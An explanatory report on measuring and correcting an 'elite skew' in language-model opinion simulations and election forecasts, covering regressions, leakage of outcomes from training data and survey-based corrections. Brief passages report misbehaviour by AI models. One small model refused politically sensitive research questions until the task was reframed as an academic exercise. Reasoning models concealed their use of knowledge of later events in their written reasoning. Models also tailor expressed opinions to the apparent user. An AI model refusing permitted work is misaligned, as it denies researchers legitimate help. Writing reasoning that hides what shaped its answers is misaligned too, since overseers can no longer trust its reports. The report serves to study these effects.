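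The platforms took an error from sources that professional poll-watchers use, and those professionals had made it too. A model can pick up the mistakes of politically engaged people this way without having learned them in training. But the count shows only that the false numbers appeared in answers, not that they changed any prediction or favored one party. To measure their effect, researchers could ask the same models for forecasts from the aggregators' tables with and without the Wedgewood rows.

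## How to test a model for an elite skew

No study appears to have directly measured whether a model's errors lean toward elite opinion, but the test is simple enough to run in a spreadsheet. Testing estimates of public opinion requires a survey that reports answers by education or income, and the model's estimates for the same questions. Testing event forecasts takes more work because the tester must establish what elites expected and use a much larger sample.

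### A regression for opinion estimates

For each policy question, the researcher calculates the signed error of the model's estimate and the elite–public gap. Fitting a straight line through the results gives

error = *a* + *b* × gap.

Suppose 62 percent of graduates and 50 percent of all adults support a policy, and the model puts public support at 56 percent. The error is 6 points and the gap is 12. If *a* is zero, *b* is 6/12 = 0.5, so the model's estimate is halfway between the public's view and the graduates'. The slope *b* estimates λ in the inheritance hypothesis, so it runs from 0 for no skew to 1 for a model that reports elite opinion as if it were everyone's. The errors may be large even when *b* is 0.

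The intercept *a* is the model's error when elites and the public agree. Its meaning depends on how the researcher codes the answers. A positive *a* is a left lean if every figure is the share of people taking the liberal side, but if the figures are the share saying yes, it means the model tends to overestimate that share.

A single question can't separate *a* from *b*, since *a* = 6 and *b* = 0 would fit the example just as well. Nor can a hundred questions if elites are about 12 points to the left of the public on all of them. In the invented figures below, each number is the percentage taking the liberal side:

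| Policy | Public | Graduates | Gap | Estimate by a model with an elite skew | Estimate by a model with a left lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path to citizenship | 50 | 62 | +12 | 56 | 56 |
| Background checks for gun sales | 70 | 70 | 0 | 70 | 76 |
| Tax on large fortunes | 60 | 48 | −12 | 54 | 66 |

The two models look identical on the citizenship question but differ on the tax question, where the graduates are to the right of the public. Across all three questions, the regression gives *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.5 for one model, and *a* = 6 and *b* = 0 for the other.

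Another reason to include economic questions is that a test limited to social issues could miss errors on economic ones. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025) reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 simulated Chinese opinion on capitalism poorly, mainly because it was inaccurate for people with low incomes (43.9 percent of the population) and people without degrees.

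The number of questions needed depends on how accurate the model is and how widely the gaps vary. An average error of 6.6 points, like that of Verasight's THESEUS, implies that the model's other errors have a standard deviation of roughly 8 points. With errors of that size, about 80 questions give an 80 percent chance of detecting a *b* of 0.25 if the gaps have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 5 points, the same chance requires about 320 questions.

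The same regression can test whether a model has absorbed elites' beliefs about the public instead of their own opinions. The researcher replaces the gap with the elites' error, which is their average guess about public support minus the real figure. If 58 percent of the public supports a wealth tax, elites guess 48 percent and the model estimates 53 percent, the model's error is half the elites' error, whatever elites think of the tax. This version needs a survey in which elites guessed public support, and few exist.

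### Patterns that imitate an elite skew

Chance error in the survey can create a slope by itself. The survey's figure for public support is used to calculate both the error and the gap, so if that figure is 2 points too high, both fall by 2. A survey of 1,000 people has a standard error of about 1.6 points, or a variance of 2.5. If the true gaps have a standard deviation of 4 points (a variance of 16) and the elite figures are exact, even a perfect model would show a *b* of 2.5 / (16 + 2.5), or about 0.14. Using one survey to calculate the errors and a different one for the gaps removes this false slope.

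Flattening, which Morris and colleagues found among simulated partisans, can also create a slope if elites are closer to 50 percent than the public on most of the chosen questions. Adding a third term to the regression, *c* × (50 − public support), allows for this, as long as elites are further from 50 percent than the public on some questions.

Models also tend to favor socially desirable answers. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) compares three models with the 2020 American National Election Studies and finds that all three overestimate the share of people who give these answers, on subjects such as gay marriage and admitting refugees. Graduates may well give those answers more often too, so either an elite skew or a social desirability bias could explain the errors. The two explanations predict different errors when the elite position is not the socially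 desirable one, as when wealthy people oppose a tax on wealth.

That comparison also shows why a researcher should report signed and absolute errors together. Llama-70B had the smallest average signed error of the three models, but only because its positive and negative errors on different questions canceled out. The number of correct predictions can also mislead. *General Decision Models* (2026) describes a simulation of the 2024 presidential election in which a model built for decisions predicted the winner in 47 of 51 contests, one more than in a simulation with GPT-4o-mini. But the decision model's average absolute error was more than twice as large (6.5 points against 3.1), and it overestimated Kamala Harris's share by 3.7 points, compared with 2.3 for GPT-4o-mini.

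Simulating a missing survey of elites would undermine the test, because the gaps between groups have to be measured from real people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) shows that when a model makes equal and opposite errors for two groups of the same size, the errors cancel in the average but add up in the difference between the groups. For example, if graduates were half the population, a model that put them 5 points too high and everyone else 5 points too low would get the total right but overstate the difference by 10 points.

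### Labeling what elites expected

An event has no elite share to subtract, so the researcher must first record which outcome elites expected. The best source is a dated expert survey that asked for probabilities. Published race ratings and newspaper editorials are alternatives, but at least two readers must label the editorials independently, without seeing the model's forecasts. The labels must be assigned before the outcome is known, because afterward it is easy to find an editorial that predicted almost any outcome.

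For each question, the signed error is the probability the system gave to the elite-expected outcome, minus 1 if that outcome happened or 0 if it didn't. If a system gives the elite-expected outcomes an average probability of 75 percent over 100 questions, and 68 of them happen, its average error is +7 percentage points, toward elite expectations.

Some questions won't get a label because the experts had no favorite. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, examined the six Senate races that the Cook Political Report, a newsletter that rates elections, called toss-ups in its last ratings before the 2026 vote. Democrats won all six, but these races can't show whether a model leaned toward the experts' choice, since the experts didn't make one.

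It also helps to know what the public expected. According to Verasight's *Half think Republicans will win the most Senate seats in 2026*, 51 percent of Americans in September 2025 expected Republicans to win the most Senate seats and 42 percent expected Democrats to. If experts thought the same, a model that overrated the Republicans' chances would have shared the public's mistake, not one particular to elites. The most informative questions are those on which experts and the public disagreed.

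Overconfidence can look like an elite skew here, because experts usually pick the favorite and an overconfident system overrates every favorite. Expert probabilities help distinguish the two. If experts gave an event 70 percent, the market price that day was 55 and the system's forecast was 60, the system was a third of the way from the market to the experts. Regressing the system's difference from the market on the experts' difference from the market gives a slope that works like *b*. An overconfident system with no skew would give the market's favorites a higher probability than the market did, whether or not the experts agreed with the price.

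### How many questions it takes

The number of independent questions needed to detect an average lean of *d*, when the errors have a standard deviation of *s*, is

*n* = (2.8 × *s* / *d*)².

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5 percent significance threshold, and 0.84, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the lean if it exists (80 percent *power*). With *s* = 0.4 and *d* = 0.05, the result is 22.4², or about 500 questions. A standard deviation of 0.4 is typical when the likelier outcome happens 80 percent of the time. For events as uncertain as a coin flip, it is 0.5, so the test needs 784 questions. Detecting a 10-point lean takes only about 125 questions at *s* = 0.4.

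Published samples of political questions are far smaller. The largest politics category in the Polymarket test by Li and colleagues had 64 questions, enough to detect a lean of about 15 points. Khandoga and colleagues calculate that their 65 territorial questions could detect a lean of 0.35 standard deviations, which would be 14 points if *s* were 0.4. They reduced the number of questions needed by scoring forecasts against later market prices, which vary less than outcomes of 0 or 1. At a standard deviation of 0.1, detecting a 5-point lean takes only 32 questions. But if the market has an elite skew, this method can't detect the same skew in a model.

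The formula assumes independent questions, which races on one election day are not, because a late swing or a shared polling error affects them all. Stevenson found that every polling miss of more than 5 points in the six toss-up races understated the Democrat. If the errors in *k* races have an average correlation of ρ with one another, the races are worth only

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Fourteen Senate races with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 14/7.5, or fewer than two. At that rate, the equivalent of 500 independent questions would take 3,750 races spread over some 268 election days, so a practical test has to draw on many countries, years and kinds of event.

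One election can also affect the answers to many questions that aren't about elections. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the example of forecasts made in September 2024 about American policy in 2025, many of which depend on who wins the presidency. A system that assumes one winner has about an even chance of doing very well on all of those questions. It would also look skewed toward elites or against them, depending on which candidate the experts had favored. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods and varying both the forecast dates and the outcome dates.

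Repeating a question adds even less evidence. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) drew 200 answers from each model for every scenario and calculated clustered standard errors, which treat answers to the same scenario as related. Otherwise, 200 answers to one question would count as 200 separate pieces of evidence about the model's errors.

### Why a model can't be told to forget

Testing on past events would supply hundreds of questions at once, but the model's training data may include the outcomes. This leakage makes a skewed model look unbiased, because the model can reproduce the recorded outcome instead of relying on conventional wisdom.

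Telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date only partly keeps it from using later knowledge. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, told nine models to forecast 477 questions from Metaculus tournaments using only what was known before January 1, 2023. Some of the questions had resolved before any of the models' training ended, and the others resolved after all of the models' training had ended. If the instruction had worked, the models should have done equally well on both sets, but it closed only 48 percent of the difference in Brier scores.

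The older questions weren't much easier for human forecasters on Metaculus, who scored 0.232 on them and 0.243 on the newer ones, while the models averaged 0.11 and 0.24. But the newer questions resolved at least two years after January 2023, so even a model that followed its instructions perfectly would have had to forecast further ahead on those. A second comparison avoids this problem by testing two models on the same questions from the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204, although it did slightly better than DeepSeek-V3.2 on questions that neither could have seen.

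Reading the models' reasoning doesn't reveal the problem. Models trained to reason at length avoided any mention of later events in 98.8 percent of their written reasoning, yet they had a larger remaining difference between the two sets than other models did (0.097 against 0.067). The instruction was also least effective for politics and geopolitics, the subjects a test for elite skew would need to cover. It closed only 33 percent of the difference there, compared with 91 percent for business questions, perhaps because elections receive so much coverage.

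The test can also leak outcomes. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a researcher could grade the question in 2025 only if she had already died. A model that works out the date of the test can therefore infer the answer. In the forecasting dataset of Halawi and colleagues (2024), at least 3.8 percent of the questions had this flaw.

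Search engines also leak information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous during the pandemic. A present-day search engine can thus show a system which past facts turned out to matter, including facts that elites overlooked at the time.

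### Three safeguards compared

The cleanest test uses *frozen forecasts*, which are recorded before the event, as Verasight's Senate forecasts were. They rule out every kind of leakage if the researcher also saves the prompts and the exact model version. But they are slow, and the model may be out of date by the time a few hundred questions have resolved.

*Questions about events after the training cutoff* allow a faster test, because the events have already happened but are not in the model's training data. The stated cutoff may not be exact, however. Paleka and colleagues told a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 that its knowledge ran to November. It then gave the correct date of a presidential meeting in November, though it may have guessed from earlier reports. They suggest leaving a margin of a few months or using only events after the model's release. The researcher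 also has to turn off web search or supply only documents dated before the events.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, supplied such documents for the Middle East conflict that began in February 2026, after the models' training ended. They asked 42 questions with checkable answers at 11 points in the war, and gave the models only news published up to each point. But they chose the points after seeing how the first days unfolded, so the choice of questions may hint at what happened. The questions also provide much less evidence than 42 independent ones would, because they all concern the same war.

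Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, shows that a strict cutoff can change how models compare. He tested 15 models on questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. On a set that included older questions, the average forecast of the small models had a Brier score 36 percent worse than that of the large commercial ones. On 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training, it was only 9 percent worse. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth, although some reshuffling is likely by chance with so few questions. Including older questions could distort a comparison of elite skew across models just as much.

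Date-limited models are trained only on text published up to a certain date. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. A researcher could use each one to forecast the elections that followed its cutoff, which would provide many separate election days without waiting for new elections. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes a model trained and tuned only on text available up to 1999.

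These models are small. Each DatedGPT model has 1.3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and took about 2,000 hours of processing on A100 chips. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes a model with 4 billion parameters that performs almost as well as ordinary models such as Gemma-3-4B on tests of common sense and language. Campaigns would use far larger systems, which may not have the same skew as a date-limited model. Date-limited models may be more useful for studying what causes a skew, because the researcher controls the training text and could vary the share written by educated people.

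Another option is to hide names and other identifying details in the question. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) notes that this reduces leakage in finance research but can damage the meaning of the text. Hiding names would be a poor choice here because a question about a populist candidate makes little sense once the candidate is anonymous.

A new survey is the equivalent of a frozen forecast for opinion estimates. For example, the results of Verasight's survey on researchers' questions could not have been available to the models beforehand, although older polls on the same subjects may have been.

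### Controls

Polls and market prices from the same day show how much of a skew the model could have copied. The researcher runs the same regression on the polls' errors and compares the slopes. If the model's *b* is 0.3 and the polls' is 0.2, at most a third of the model's slope originated with the model. The dates have to match. On Douven's 208 initial questions, the market's final prices had a Brier score of 0.098, against 0.266 for the average of the models, but those prices reflected information that came out after the models' training data ended. He therefore also looked up each price on the day a model's training data ended. The market was still more accurate, with the models' scores averaging about twice the market's.

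Comparing a base model, which has only been pretrained, with its tuned version can help locate the cause. A slope that is the same in both suggests that it came from the pretraining text, while one that appears only after tuning suggests that it came from the example answers or the raters. Base models don't reliably answer direct questions, so the researcher should use the same method to read the probability each version gives to each answer option.

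Researchers need to vary wording and order because Shor and colleagues found that reordering a persona's traits can move an estimate by more than ten points. If different orders produce estimates with a standard deviation of 10 points, averaging 20 of them reduces this source of error to about 2 points. For forecasts, "yes" should be the outcome elites expect in half the questions and "no" in the other half, so that a tendency to say yes cancels out. Researchers could also vary who seems to be asking, since models tailor the opinions they express to the apparent user.

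A model can refuse the questions that matter most to the test. In Douven's study, the small model Llama 3.1 8B at first refused 22.6 percent of the questions, all of them politically sensitive. It answered most of these after a short message described the task as an academic exercise. The results should include any questions that remain unanswered and the size of the elite–public gap on them. "Don't know" answers need the same care, because leaving them out can change the size of an error considerably, as it does on Morris's zoning question.

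Researchers should record all these choices, including which group counts as the elite, before they see the results. A researcher who tries eight independent versions of the test, each at the usual 5 percent significance threshold, has a 34 percent chance of finding at least one "significant" skew in a model that has none. Khandoga and colleagues used a stricter threshold to account for their eight main tests.

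### Which studies meet these conditions

| Study | Signed errors | Outcome unknown to the model | Polls or market prices for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, Senate races | Yes | Yes, frozen five weeks ahead | Yes, same day |
| Jonaitis and colleagues, House vote | Yes | Yes, made before the election | Yes |
| Parikh and colleagues, candidates' popularity | Yes | Yes, collected during the campaign | Yes |
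| Khandoga and colleagues, war in Ukraine | Yes, against market prices | For three of four models | Yes |
| Douven, Manifold questions | No | For 94 of 254 questions | Yes, matched to each cutoff |
| Li and colleagues, Polymarket questions | No | For some models | No |

None of the six compares its errors with elite opinions or expectations. The nearest precedent for the regression is *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), which relates three models' errors on two vaccine questions to six traits of 340 respondents. On vaccine safety, all three models made smaller errors for more educated people, though the least educated group had only 21 members. Once the regression included all six traits, only party was associated with larger errors in every model. Each step toward the Republican end of a seven-point scale added 0.05 to 0.19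 to the expected error. Because the errors are absolute, they show which people the models misjudged but not in which direction.

Verasight's published tables are enough for a first attempt. Regressing the errors on the graduate gap for the three everyday questions discussed earlier (degrees, health care and unplugging from devices) gives a *b* of 5.9. No blend of graduate and public opinion could produce a slope so far above 1, so most of it must come from errors unrelated to the gap. Using all 52 questions would help, but with an average error of 14.5 points and gaps that have a standard deviation of 10 points, the test could reliably detect only a *b* of about 0.7 or more.

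## How to correct a skewed forecast

A researcher who finds an elite skew can change the prompt, change the model or adjust the final figure. Published tests of these remedies appear to measure overall error or a related bias rather than elite skew, so they are only a rough guide to how well each remedy would work here. The easiest remedies need no new human data, but the most dependable one needs a survey of real people.

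### Changing the prompt

*Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* tested whether techniques that make people answer surveys more frankly also work on simulated respondents. The most successful rewording used neutral language and asked how "this respondent" would answer instead of what "you" think. The test scored answers to nine questions from 0 (least socially desirable) to 1 (most). The average gap between simulated and real scores fell from 0.31 to 0.25 for the small Llama model and from 0.20 to 0.15 for GPT-4.1-mini, but rose from 0.18 to 0.22 for the large Llama model.

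One rewording can't suit every question. For example, the large Llama model already underestimated support for gay marriage by 0.17, so a prompt that discouraged socially desirable answers widened the gap to 0.36. Another standard technique, promising not to judge the answers, also widened GPT-4.1-mini's average gap, from 0.20 to 0.26.

Changing the layout of a prompt can turn an overestimate into an underestimate. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's simulated answers with a 2020 South Korean survey in which people rated the accuracy of 36 claims about COVID-19 from 1 to 4. Real respondents gave the true claims an average rating of 3.13. The simulated average was 3.45 when the model rated all the claims at once and 2.98 when it rated them one at a time. Adding five real respondents' answers to the one-at-a-time prompt as examples brought the simulated average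 to 3.13, the same as the real one. These results come from a single survey.

More information about each person can help further, but someone has to collect it. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (Hou and Wang, 2026) describes a study of 1,052 Americans by Park and colleagues. Simulations correctly predicted 60.4 percent of a person's survey answers from demographic traits alone, and 72.8 percent from an interview transcript and other survey answers. People who took the survey twice repeated their answers 79.5 percent of the time, so the extra information closed about two-thirds of the gap between the demographic simulations and people's own consistency.

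Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, had less success with a Taiwanese election survey. They gave three language models 28 of each respondent's answers, along with the overall distribution of answers to each question, and asked them to predict 14 others. The best model was right 52 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for always guessing the most common answer. A conventional statistical model trained on about 960 other respondents reached 58 percent. The language models did worst on whether Taiwan should move toward independence or unification, the central dispute in its politics, averaging 23 percent compared with the statistical model's 56 percent.

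Adding detail can also overcorrect a forecast. When the Amsterdam team added biographies, memories and news, its 2026 estimate went 10 points past the polls. Without real answers for comparison, a researcher can't know when to stop adding detail.

### Reading the model's internal activity

A tuned model often puts nearly all its probability on one answer, which can hide weaker associations it has learned between groups and parties. In *Reading Between the Tokens*, Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) try to recover these associations with a method they call *mechanistic forecasting*. They measure the activity each persona produces inside the model instead of using the model's answer.

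The researchers collected parties' positions from voting-advice websites, such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat. For each party, they trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that recognizes the party's statements from the model's internal activity. A language model contains many fixed components that, when active, make particular words more or less likely. The researchers selected the components that most closely matched or opposed each probe. They then reversed each component's effect and kept the component only if the reversal made the party's name less likely.

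They then ran personas through the model and calculated a score for each party:

score = (1/*K*) Σ *mᵢ* cos *θᵢ*.

Here *K* is the number of components linked to the party, *mᵢ* is how strongly the persona activates component *i*, and *θᵢ* is the angle between that component and the probe. The cosine gives more weight to components closely aligned with the probe and negative weight to those that work against the party. Averaging the scores over many personas gives an estimate of which groups support which party.

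Ball and colleagues tested seven open models on six national elections from 2019 to 2024. The internal scores often came closer to election surveys than the models' answer probabilities did, especially for tuned models. In the United States and Britain, the gains were most consistent for age, education and employment. The education result is encouraging because elite skew partly comes from misjudging how people with less schooling vote. But the gains were weaker for demographic traits in New Zealand and for views on immigration in Germany.

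The method worked best when the answer probabilities were widely spread, which a forecaster can check in advance. But some of the reported improvement comes from using the internal estimate only where it was closer to the survey, and nobody can make that choice before seeing the survey. Four of the six elections took place before 2022, so the models may have learned their results in training. Mechanistic forecasting also needs access to a model's internal activity, which companies don't give users of their commercial models.

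### Averaging several models

Averaging reduces random errors but leaves a shared lean in place. Suppose every model overestimates support for a policy by 5 points because all of them learned the same conventional wisdom. Each also makes its own random errors, with a standard deviation of 6 points. The typical error of an average of *k* models is

RMSE = √(5² + 6²/*k*).

That is 7.8 points for one model, 5.8 for four and 5.2 for sixteen. Adding more models never brings it below 5 points, because averaging cancels a lean only when the models lean in opposite directions. Real models also share some of their random errors, so the actual gain from averaging would be smaller.

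Simulating more respondents with one model does not remove the model's bias, and it makes the result look more certain than it is. Hou and Wang give an example in which true support is 45 percent and the model's answers average 50 percent. A nominal 95 percent confidence interval contains the true value 81 percent of the time with 100 simulated answers, but only 11 percent of the time with 1,000.

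The lean also matters when a researcher averages a model's estimate with a real survey. Hou and Wang consider an unbiased survey with a standard error of 5 points and a simulation with a standard error of 1 point but a lean of 10 points. Weighting each by its apparent precision gives the simulation 96 percent of the weight and produces a typical error of 9.7 points. The best weight for the simulation is about 20 percent, which lowers the error to 4.5 points, only slightly better than the survey's 5. Finding that weight requires knowing the size of the lean, which requires answers from real people.

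### Training on survey answers

Fine-tuning on survey data teaches a model how different groups actually answer. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, built a dataset called SubPOP for this purpose. It has 3,362 questions and about 70,000 records, each showing how one group of Americans, such as people in the South, answered one question. During training, the model receives a group and a question and gives a probability to each answer option. The training then adjusts the model to reduce

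*D* = Σ *pₖ* ln(*pₖ* / *mₖ*),

where *pₖ* is the share of the group that chose option *k* and *mₖ* is the model's probability for it. *D* is zero for a perfect match and rises steeply when the model neglects a common answer. If half the group chose an option, that option adds 0.11 to *D* when the model gives it 40 percent and 1.96 when the model gives it 1 percent. The training therefore strongly discourages the near-certainty that tuned models often show.

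Suh and colleagues trained four models on Pew surveys and tested them on questions from other Pew surveys and from the General Social Survey, which a different organization runs. The distance between simulated and real answers fell by about a third or more for every model on both sets. For the largest, Llama 3 70B, it fell from 0.138 to 0.094 on the Pew questions. Because of sampling error in the surveys, even a perfect model would have scored about 0.031.

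Real groups with similar schooling give similar answers, but Llama 2 reproduced this pattern only after tuning, including for four education levels that were absent from the training data. The distance between the model's answers and the real ones fell from 0.161 to 0.101 for people without a high school diploma and from 0.174 to 0.106 for people with postgraduate education, so the model improved about as much for the less educated group as for the more educated one.

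Adding more training data brings smaller and smaller improvements. Training on a quarter of SubPOP produced 72 to 78 percent of the full improvement, and Suh and colleagues estimate that reaching a distance of 0.07 with the model Mistral 7B would take 25 times as much data as they had. Some of their test surveys were older than the training surveys, so the results show that the training carries over to new questions, but not that the trained model can predict changes in opinion.

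Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) later got less favorable results in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, when they tried SubPOP training on two newer Pew questions, about living standards and the Supreme Court. The simulated averages missed the real ones by 45 and 33 percent, compared with 48 and 31 percent for models given only demographic prompts. On a third question, about how many calories people eat, SubPOP training roughly doubled the error, to 181 percent. Training on opinion questions is unlikely to help with calories, but it brought no clear gain on Pew's own questions either. Two questions are a small test, but the result is a reason for caution about relying on SubPOP training.

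Other researchers are trying to use less data. Choi and colleagues describe Distribution Shift Alignment, a method that trains a model on how answers change from one group to another and reduces the real data needed by 53 to 69 percent. In their own test, they fine-tuned a model on data from only 74 South Korean respondents. Real people rated the false claims about COVID-19 at 2.04 on average. The tuned model averaged 1.57 when it wrote out its answers and 2.01 when an added classification layer chose them, so its accuracy depended on the output method as well as the data.

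### Correcting the estimate with a small real sample

*Prediction-powered inference* leaves the model as it is and uses a real survey to measure its error. The researcher first has the model answer for *N* personas that represent the population, perhaps drawn from census records. The model also answers for each of *n* real respondents, based on the same kinds of traits. The corrected estimate is

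(1/*N*) Σ *fⱼ* + (1/*n*) Σ (*yᵢ* − *fᵢ*),

where *f* is the model's answer for a person and *y* is the person's real answer. The first sum runs over the personas and the second over the respondents.

Suppose the model predicts that 58 percent of the population supports a policy. For 500 real respondents it predicts 57 percent, but only 49 percent of them support the policy. The corrected estimate is 58 + (49 − 57) = 50 percent. This is a point higher than the survey result because the model predicts slightly less support in the sample than in the population, which suggests that the sample contained slightly too few likely supporters. If the model had overestimated support by another 20 points in both predictions, the corrected estimate would still be 78 + (49 − 77) = 50 percent.

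The correction works whatever caused the lean, but the model adds precision only if its answers track real differences between people. The variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

Var(*f*)/*N* + Var(*y* − *f*)/*n*,

compared with Var(*y*)/*n* for the survey alone. Personas are cheap, so *N* can be large enough to make the first term negligible. The model then helps only when its errors, *y* − *f*, vary less than the answers themselves. If it gives everyone the same answer, its errors vary exactly as much as the real answers do, and the corrected estimate is just the survey result. If it gives yes and no equally often but at random, on a question that divides people evenly, the variance doubles from 0.25/*n* to 0.5/*n*. The researcher would have done better to ignore the model.

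To prevent such a loss, researchers can multiply the model's answers by a number λ between 0 and 1 wherever they appear in the formula. This λ is unrelated to the one that measures elite skew. Setting it to 0 gives the survey result alone, and setting it to 1 gives the full correction. With the best choice of λ, the estimate from a survey of *n* people is as precise as an uncorrected survey of *n*/(1 − *R*²) people, where *R*² is the share of the variation in real answers that the model predicts. At an *R*² of 0.1, 500 respondents give the precision of 556, and the standard error in the example falls only from 2.24 to 2.12 points.

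*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) measured the gain from adding AI predictions to surveys on 83 questions about opinions and health, using more than three million census records for the population. On opinion questions, the best language model increased the effective sample size by 2.8 percent, equivalent to about 100 extra interviews in a survey of 3,544 people. Statistical models trained on real answers increased it by 6.5 to 7.5 percent. The census records don't include party, which limits how well any model can predict political opinions from them. Language models compared better with statistical models when real answers were scarce. GPT-5-mini predicted people's ratings of their own health about as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 answers.

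### Combining the correction with fine-tuning

Krsteski and colleagues compared four ways of simulating answers, each with and without a correction based on 100 real respondents. The table shows averages for the calorie question and the two Pew questions, using the best λ.

| Method | Error before correction | Error after correction | Gain in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic prompt | 55.6% | 4.3% | 4.0% |
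| Prompt with a profile based on past answers | 50.8% | 5.4% | 6.9% |
| Fine-tuning on SubPOP | 86.2% | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Fine-tuning on the same survey's earlier answers | 34.7% | 2.8% | 1.7% |

The large drop in error came mostly from the 100 people's answers, which alone would have given an unbiased estimate of the average. The last column shows that adding a model made that estimate only slightly more precise. The best λ averaged between 0.05 and 0.3, so the correction gave the models' answers little weight. Giving them full weight (λ = 1) reduced the effective sample size by 32 to 43 percent. The largest gain on any question, 14 percent, came from using people's past answers to predict how much they ate.

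Krsteski and colleagues also asked how to divide 1,000 real answers between fine-tuning and correction. On the calorie question, bias was lowest when they used 20 percent for fine-tuning and the rest for correction. Precision was highest with 80 percent for fine-tuning, but that result was very uncertain.

The people whose answers are used to tune a model can't also be used to measure its errors, because a model that has memorized their answers will appear to make no errors on them. When Choi and colleagues used the same 74 respondents for both, the correction moved the tuned model's average for false claims only from 1.57 to 1.58, far from the real average of 2.04.

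A small sample also has its own chance errors. Before correction, Choi and colleagues' four prompting methods gave average estimates for false claims between 1.77 and 2.06. After correction, all four gave 2.11 or 2.12. The correction improved the worst estimate but worsened the other three, which had been within 0.03 of the truth.

Correcting the overall figure can make the estimates for some groups less accurate. In Krsteski and colleagues' data, the correction reduced the calorie error for men from 13.9 to 8.7 percent but raised it for women from 4.6 to 7.3 percent. Correcting an elite skew could cause the same problem. Suppose a model overestimates support by 8 points among people without degrees, who make up 65 percent of the population, and is exactly right about graduates. Subtracting the average error of 5.2 points from everyone corrects the overall figure but leaves the estimate for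 non-graduates 2.8 points too high and makes the one for graduates 5.2 points too low. Correcting each group separately would avoid this if the survey includes enough people from each.

### Correcting forecasts of events

Researchers have to correct event forecasts using past outcomes or better inputs, because they can't collect data on next month's events the way they can survey people about a policy today.

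*Recalibration* compares a system's past probabilities with what happened and adjusts new forecasts to match. One common version works with log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)):

new log-odds = *a* + *b* × old log-odds.

For an overconfident system, *b* comes out below 1 and pulls forecasts toward 50 percent. But this kind of recalibration can miss an elite skew completely. Suppose a system gives 60 percent to each of 100 events. Experts expect half of them to happen, and 50 percent of those do. Experts expect the other half not to happen, but 70 percent of those happen. Overall, 60 percent of the events happen, so the system looks perfectly calibrated. Yet its forecasts are 10 points too high for the first half and 10 points too low for the second, both in the direction of the experts' view.

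Correcting the skew requires an extra term, −*c* × *E*, where *E* is +1 if experts expect the event and −1 if they don't. In this example, a *c* of 0.42 would lower the first set of forecasts to about 50 percent and raise the second to about 70 percent. Estimating *c* reliably takes about as many labeled questions as detecting the skew, which can be several hundred.

Another option is to train the model itself on resolved questions, rewarding forecasts that score well. Over enough questions, this should favor accurate probabilities over skewed ones. But a single outcome is a very noisy measure of a forecast's accuracy. If an event has a 60 percent chance of happening, a skewed forecast of 55 percent still scores better than the correct one in the 40 percent of cases where the event doesn't happen.

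In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) used math problems with answers between 25 and 75 to test how much this noise matters. In one condition, he treated each answer as a probability and rewarded the model according to a random outcome of 0 or 100. In one run the model learned almost as well as with the real answers, and in another it learned little more than how to format a reply.

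Levy trained a small model on the current prices of 512 Polymarket questions instead of their outcomes. Its forecasts ended up closer to market prices than those of the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This comparison measures agreement with the market, so a model trained this way would learn any skew in the prices and score better for it. The models also read summaries from a search tool with internet access, and those summaries may have included the prices.

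If the skew comes from a system's sources, a wider range of sources could help. But adding Ukrainian sources to the English ones barely reduced the skew in forecasts of the war in Ukraine. Replacing some of the English sources might reduce it more.

### When the error changes sign

The simplest correction is to subtract the last election's error from the next estimate, but this works only if the error persists. Yu and colleagues' most accurate method overstated Kamala Harris's margin by about 6 points in 2024. Verasight's 2026 Senate estimates were 5.7 points too Republican on average, so subtracting 6 points from the Democratic margin would have roughly doubled the error to 11.7 points.

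Suppose a method's error averages *m* points over many elections and varies around that average with a standard deviation of *s*, independently from one election to the next. The typical error is √(*m*² + *s*²) without a correction and √(2*s*²) after subtracting the previous election's error from the new forecast, so the correction helps only if *m* is larger than *s*. If *m* is 2 points and *s* is 5, the correction raises the typical error from 5.4 to 7.1 points.

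The best fraction of the last error to subtract is *m*²/(*m*² + *s*²), or about 14 percent here. Averaging the errors from several elections gives a better estimate of the lasting lean, but models change so quickly that few have a record covering more than one election. Correcting with a new survey avoids this problem because the survey measures the current error.

### When the survey is wrong too

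Prediction-powered inference adjusts a model's estimates toward the answers of people who took a survey. Wei and Zhu warn that it can't fix errors caused by people who refused to take part or whom the survey couldn't reach. Weighting can restore the right share of people without degrees, but it can't help if the ones who respond are more interested in politics than the ones who don't. Correcting a forecast with such a survey could bring back the blind spot the researcher was trying to remove.

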